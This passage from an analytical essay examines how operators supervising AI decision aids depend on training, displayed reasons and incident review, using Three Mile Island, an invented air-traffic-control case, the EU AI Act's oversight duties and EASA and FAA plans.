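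One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel had gone out, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another instrument led them to overestimate how much water was left, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They could have stopped the leak at any time by closing a second valve, but no one did so for more than two hours. A presidential commission found that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident. It also blamed their training, the plant's procedures and the design of the control room.

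The Three Mile Island operators had a working control but did not understand enough to use it. Better training and a light that showed the valve's true position would have helped them. A nurse whose pump has no stop button needs a different pump, because she lacks the control itself. It would be unfair to blame the operators or the nurse as if they had had both the control and the understanding to use it.

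The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's argument. Prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, which is the pattern Elish describes. But the operator did have some control, because she could have watched the road. Developers and managers had decided that the system would delay its braking and that operators would work alone. An inquiry can hold them responsible for those decisions as well as holding the operator responsible for looking away.

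Holding operators strictly responsible may keep them alert, but the threat of blame can only improve what they are able to do. Punishing an operator for missing a warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact would not help the next one react in time, and it could reduce the pressure on the company to provide an earlier warning.

The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* advises designers to think carefully about the balance between computer assistance and the sense of control, particularly when the person supervising a task will be held responsible for its failures. The advice is sound, but a designer who increased that person's sense of control without increasing her actual control could leave her worse off. She might agree to take responsibility for a system she cannot control, and blame herself when it fails.

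Liu and Xu argue that responsibility is easier to assign when people can show that they met their reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. An operator can show this only if the records include what she was able to do, as well as what she saw and did. An investigator would need to know whether the stop button worked, whether she had authority to press it, how quickly it would have taken effect, and how many other systems she was supervising.

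## How the three supports fit together, and what the rules require

An operator who is accountable for a decision usually uses her training, her display and the lessons of earlier reviews together. An invented case from air traffic control illustrates what each contributes.

### Advice to turn left

An airliner and a cargo plane are flying at 35,000 feet on crossing routes. In four minutes they will pass 2 nautical miles apart, but the controller must keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart. An AI assistant advises her to turn the airliner 20 degrees left.

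The turn would take the airliner, which is at 35,000 feet, across the path of a business jet that is at 32,000 feet and climbing at 1,500 feet a minute. The assistant predicts that when the paths cross in four minutes, the jet will be at 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above the airliner. Only 1,000 feet is needed. But the controller has told the jet's pilot to stop climbing at 35,000 feet, which was safe while the airliner kept to its original route. The jet will get there in two minutes, so both aircraft would be at the same altitude when their paths cross. The assistant works from radar and does not receive the altitudes that controllers assign.

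Before her shift, the controller needs to know that the assistant lacks these cleared altitudes and so expects a climbing aircraft to keep climbing. She also needs practice in comparing its predictions with her own instructions. During the conflict, the display should highlight the business jet and show a line such as "Passes 3,000 feet below business jet, predicted at 38,000 feet". She sees that the prediction can't be right, and she can either turn the cargo plane instead or follow the advice and tell the jet to stop at 33,000 feet.

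Afterwards, reviewers should compare the prediction with the jet's actual climb and find out what the controller saw and did. They should also search the records for other advice that depended on an aircraft about to level off, including advice that her colleagues accepted without harm.

### Removing one support at a time

Without the training, the controller sees the same line on her screen, and a gap of 3,000 feet looks more than sufficient. If she notices that 38,000 feet differs from her instruction, she may assume that a colleague has since cleared the jet to climb higher. She turns the airliner left and creates a new conflict. Automatic warnings in the control room and the cockpits would probably alert people before a collision, but would leave them much less time to act.

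Without the display of reasons, the trained controller still knows what kind of mistake to look for, but her screen shows only "Turn airliner left 20 degrees". If six aircraft in her sector are climbing and each takes ten seconds to check, she may need a minute to find the one that matters. When she is too busy for that, she can accept the advice unchecked or reject any advice that arrives while an aircraft is climbing. If 30 of the 40 recommendations in a shift arrive while aircraft are climbing, and 2 of those 30 contain the mistake she was trained to look for, rejecting all 30 would mean losing 28 good recommendations to avoid 2 bad ones.

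Without review, the controller still catches today's error, but the assistant keeps making it. If it makes the error 100 times a year across the control centre and controllers catch 97, about three bad turns get through each year. A review could lead engineers to remove the cause. The lack of review may also have weakened training and explanation earlier. If the developers had never learned that the assistant needed cleared altitudes, instructors could not have taught controllers about the problem, and designers would have had little reason to display the jet's predicted altitude.

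### After an update

Suppose engineers then connect the assistant to the cleared altitudes that controllers type into their system. The new version makes fewer errors, but some of what the controller learned is no longer true.

| What she learned | After the update | What may happen if nobody tells her |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant only advises, and she gives the instruction | Still true | Nothing |
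| It expects climbing aircraft to keep climbing | False | She wastes time on checks or rejects good advice |
| Typing in a cleared altitude late does not affect its advice | False | She accepts advice based on an altitude she has already changed |
| In the practice case, she should reject the left turn | The new version may not recommend that turn | She rehearses an outdated response |

The late entry is the most dangerous. Suppose the controller clears the business jet to 39,000 feet and enters this, then tells the pilot by radio to stop at 35,000 but has not yet entered the change. The assistant again predicts 38,000 feet, and the display shows the same line as in the original case. With the old version she would have checked the prediction, but after reading that the assistant "now uses cleared altitudes", she may not. The experiments on updates also showed that a more accurate version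 could make people's decisions worse.

Findings from past reviews also go out of date when the system is updated. The 97% catch rate is for an error that the new version seldom makes, so it doesn't show how often controllers will catch the new error.

### Which supports can replace each other

Instructors can teach a limit that stays the same from one shift to the next, or designers can put it on the screen. If the words "cleared altitudes not used" appeared beside each prediction, an untrained controller would have some chance of catching the error. But she would also see those words hundreds of times when they made no difference, and might stop reading them. A notice also can't give her practice in finding another way to separate the aircraft.

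Training can replace some displayed reasons, as EASA's idea of latent explainability suggests. A controller who knows how the assistant chooses between left and right may be able to work out why it chose left. But training can't give her facts about the present conflict, such as where this jet is or what altitude the assistant predicts for it, so she needs a live source for them.

Neither a course nor a display can cover a weakness that nobody has found. Developers can find some weaknesses by simulation before the system enters service, so testing can replace part of review, but only for situations they think to simulate. Review comes too late to help the aircraft in the original event, so it can replace a live explanation only if the controller doesn't need the reasons to decide what to do.

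After an update, a display is up to date immediately if it takes its information from the version that is running, while a course stays out of date until an instructor revises it and the controller takes it again. For example, the line "Based on clearance to 39,000 feet" would show the controller at once that the assistant had an old instruction. These conclusions come from reasoning about one case, since most experiments have varied only one support at a time.

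### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, includes duties that correspond to training, display and review. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both the old and the new wording. In the Act, an "operator" is a business or public body. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The doctor who supervises the system is one of the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

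| Article | Who must act | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy | Whether any individual reaches a given level |
| 12, logs | Providers | Automatic records of events relevant to risk and monitoring | Whether the records include what the operator saw |
| 13, instructions | Providers | Information for deployers on purpose, accuracy, known limits and how to interpret outputs | Whether the person doing the work reads or understands it |
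| 14, human oversight | Providers | A system that people can understand, monitor, override and stop | Whether those people have shown that they can do so |
| 26, deployers' duties | Deployers | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | How the deployer should establish their competence |

Article 4 has applied to AI systems of all kinds since February 2025. It originally required organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and added to the burden on smaller ones. A general course on AI could therefore satisfy Article 4 even if it did not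 mention the system a trainee uses on their own ward.

The other four articles apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 comes closest to requiring understanding, because the provider must supply the system to the deployer in a form that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. But enabling overseers to understand a system does not ensure that they do. The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, but the Act does not expressly require it to report how many users could predict a failure. A regulator could reasonably ask the provider to test this and submit the results as evidence, but the provider could argue that a clear manual and screen are enough.

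Article 26 requires training and competence, but a hospital might try to show both with a certificate of attendance. The physicians in Pakistan who did worse with ChatGPT's flawed advice had all completed a 20-hour course. No single test would suit all the systems the Act covers, from recruitment software to power grids, which is an argument for leaving tests out of it. The Commission could suggest suitable tests for each field in the guidelines it is due to issue on applying these articles.

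The duties on review are also incomplete. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, tell the provider about serious incidents, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk as defined in the Act. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm such as death, serious injury or major disruption, so an error that a doctor catches in time does not qualify. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but it does not require them to discuss what they find with the staff who use it.

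The Act also does little to keep operators' knowledge up to date. The instructions must describe necessary maintenance, such as software updates, and any changes the provider had planned when it first had the system assessed. But the Act does not specifically require anyone to tell each operator which of her habits an update has made unsafe.

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

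### Air traffic control compared with medicine

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not air traffic, and its list of regulated aviation products covers only security and unmanned aircraft, so neither list includes air traffic control. Instead, Article 108 requires the EU to take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those articles include the duties on logs, instructions and oversight, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. Article 4 is not limited to high-risk systems, so it probably already applies to the controller's employer.

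The assistant that recommended the left turn would also have to count as a safety component. It should qualify because the amended definition includes components whose failure endangers people, and the assistant's advice could put two aircraft in conflict. That ground should apply even though a developer might describe the assistant as only assisting users or making a service more efficient, which the Parliament and Council do not consider a safety function.

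EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four broad levels:

- **Level 0:** the system processes information without any link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** it assists people, as the controller's assistant does.
- **Level 2:** it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, for example by sending the turn to the airliner itself.
- **Level 3:** it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

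In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a flight school says people can override a system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. A live explanation at Level 3B would not help anyone change the outcome, so safety would depend more on testing beforehand and review afterwards. He reports that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

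On 10 November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, based on the parts of the AI Act that aviation rules must take into account. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to each field of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA told Halldale that systems in certified environments would not be allowed to learn during operation, so they would change only through controlled, documented updates. That would prevent the assistant from changing without notice, but a controller would learn about a documented change only if somebody included it in her training or showed it on her screen. Organisations would also have to keep records for investigations and safety improvement. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants safeguards against anyone using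 pilots' data to punish them.

EASA followed this in June 2026 with draft guidance on Level 3 and on further AI techniques, such as learning by trial and error. EASA did not include the second proposal in its September 2026 list of recent steps. It also suggested questions for aviation authorities to ask about each AI system, including how its developers have dealt with training and explanations and whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. None of the questions is about whether users have passed a test of their understanding.

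The Act applies more directly to medicine. If the sepsis program counts as a high-risk medical device, Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 will apply to it from 2 August 2028. The Commission may relax some of the provider's duties where medical device law gives equal protection, but it cannot relax Article 26. The hospital will therefore have to assign trained and competent people to oversee the program. Whether the controller's employer has an equivalent duty depends on aviation law.

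However, controllers in Europe already have to pass assessments to get a licence and to keep working in a particular sector. EASA's plan for the AI rules lists controllers and training organisations among those affected. An assessor could add a case like the business jet to the controller's regular check, and a new case after each update. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets out a comparable routine for hospitals to test what a doctor knows about a particular program.

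### The American traffic-management tool

The FAA is introducing an $875 million AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). According to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, a 2026 NPR report, the FAA will pilot it first at three major airports in the Washington area. The tool is for traffic managers, who plan routes and schedules across the airspace, not the controllers who keep aircraft apart. It uses more than 200 data sources, covering factors such as weather, congestion and runway closures, to recommend changes to flights. It would probably be at Level 1 under EASA's scheme.

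Phillip Buckendorf, whose company is building the tool, told NPR that "the machine never makes a decision". He was describing the managers' authority, not how well they understand the tool's recommendations. A manager cannot check 200 sources herself, so she needs to know which ones most influenced a recommendation, how old they are and what information the tool lacks. She often plans further ahead than a controller, so she may have time to read a longer explanation.

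KUNR's report does not describe how managers will train, what reasons the tool will display or who will review its errors, though the FAA may have covered all this in its own documents. Buckendorf invited sceptics to "come and see" the technology. A demonstration could show them what the tool recommends, but not how often managers reject a bad recommendation. To measure that, the FAA could give managers a mixture of good and bad recommendations in a simulator, publish how often they accept each kind, and repeat the test after each major update.
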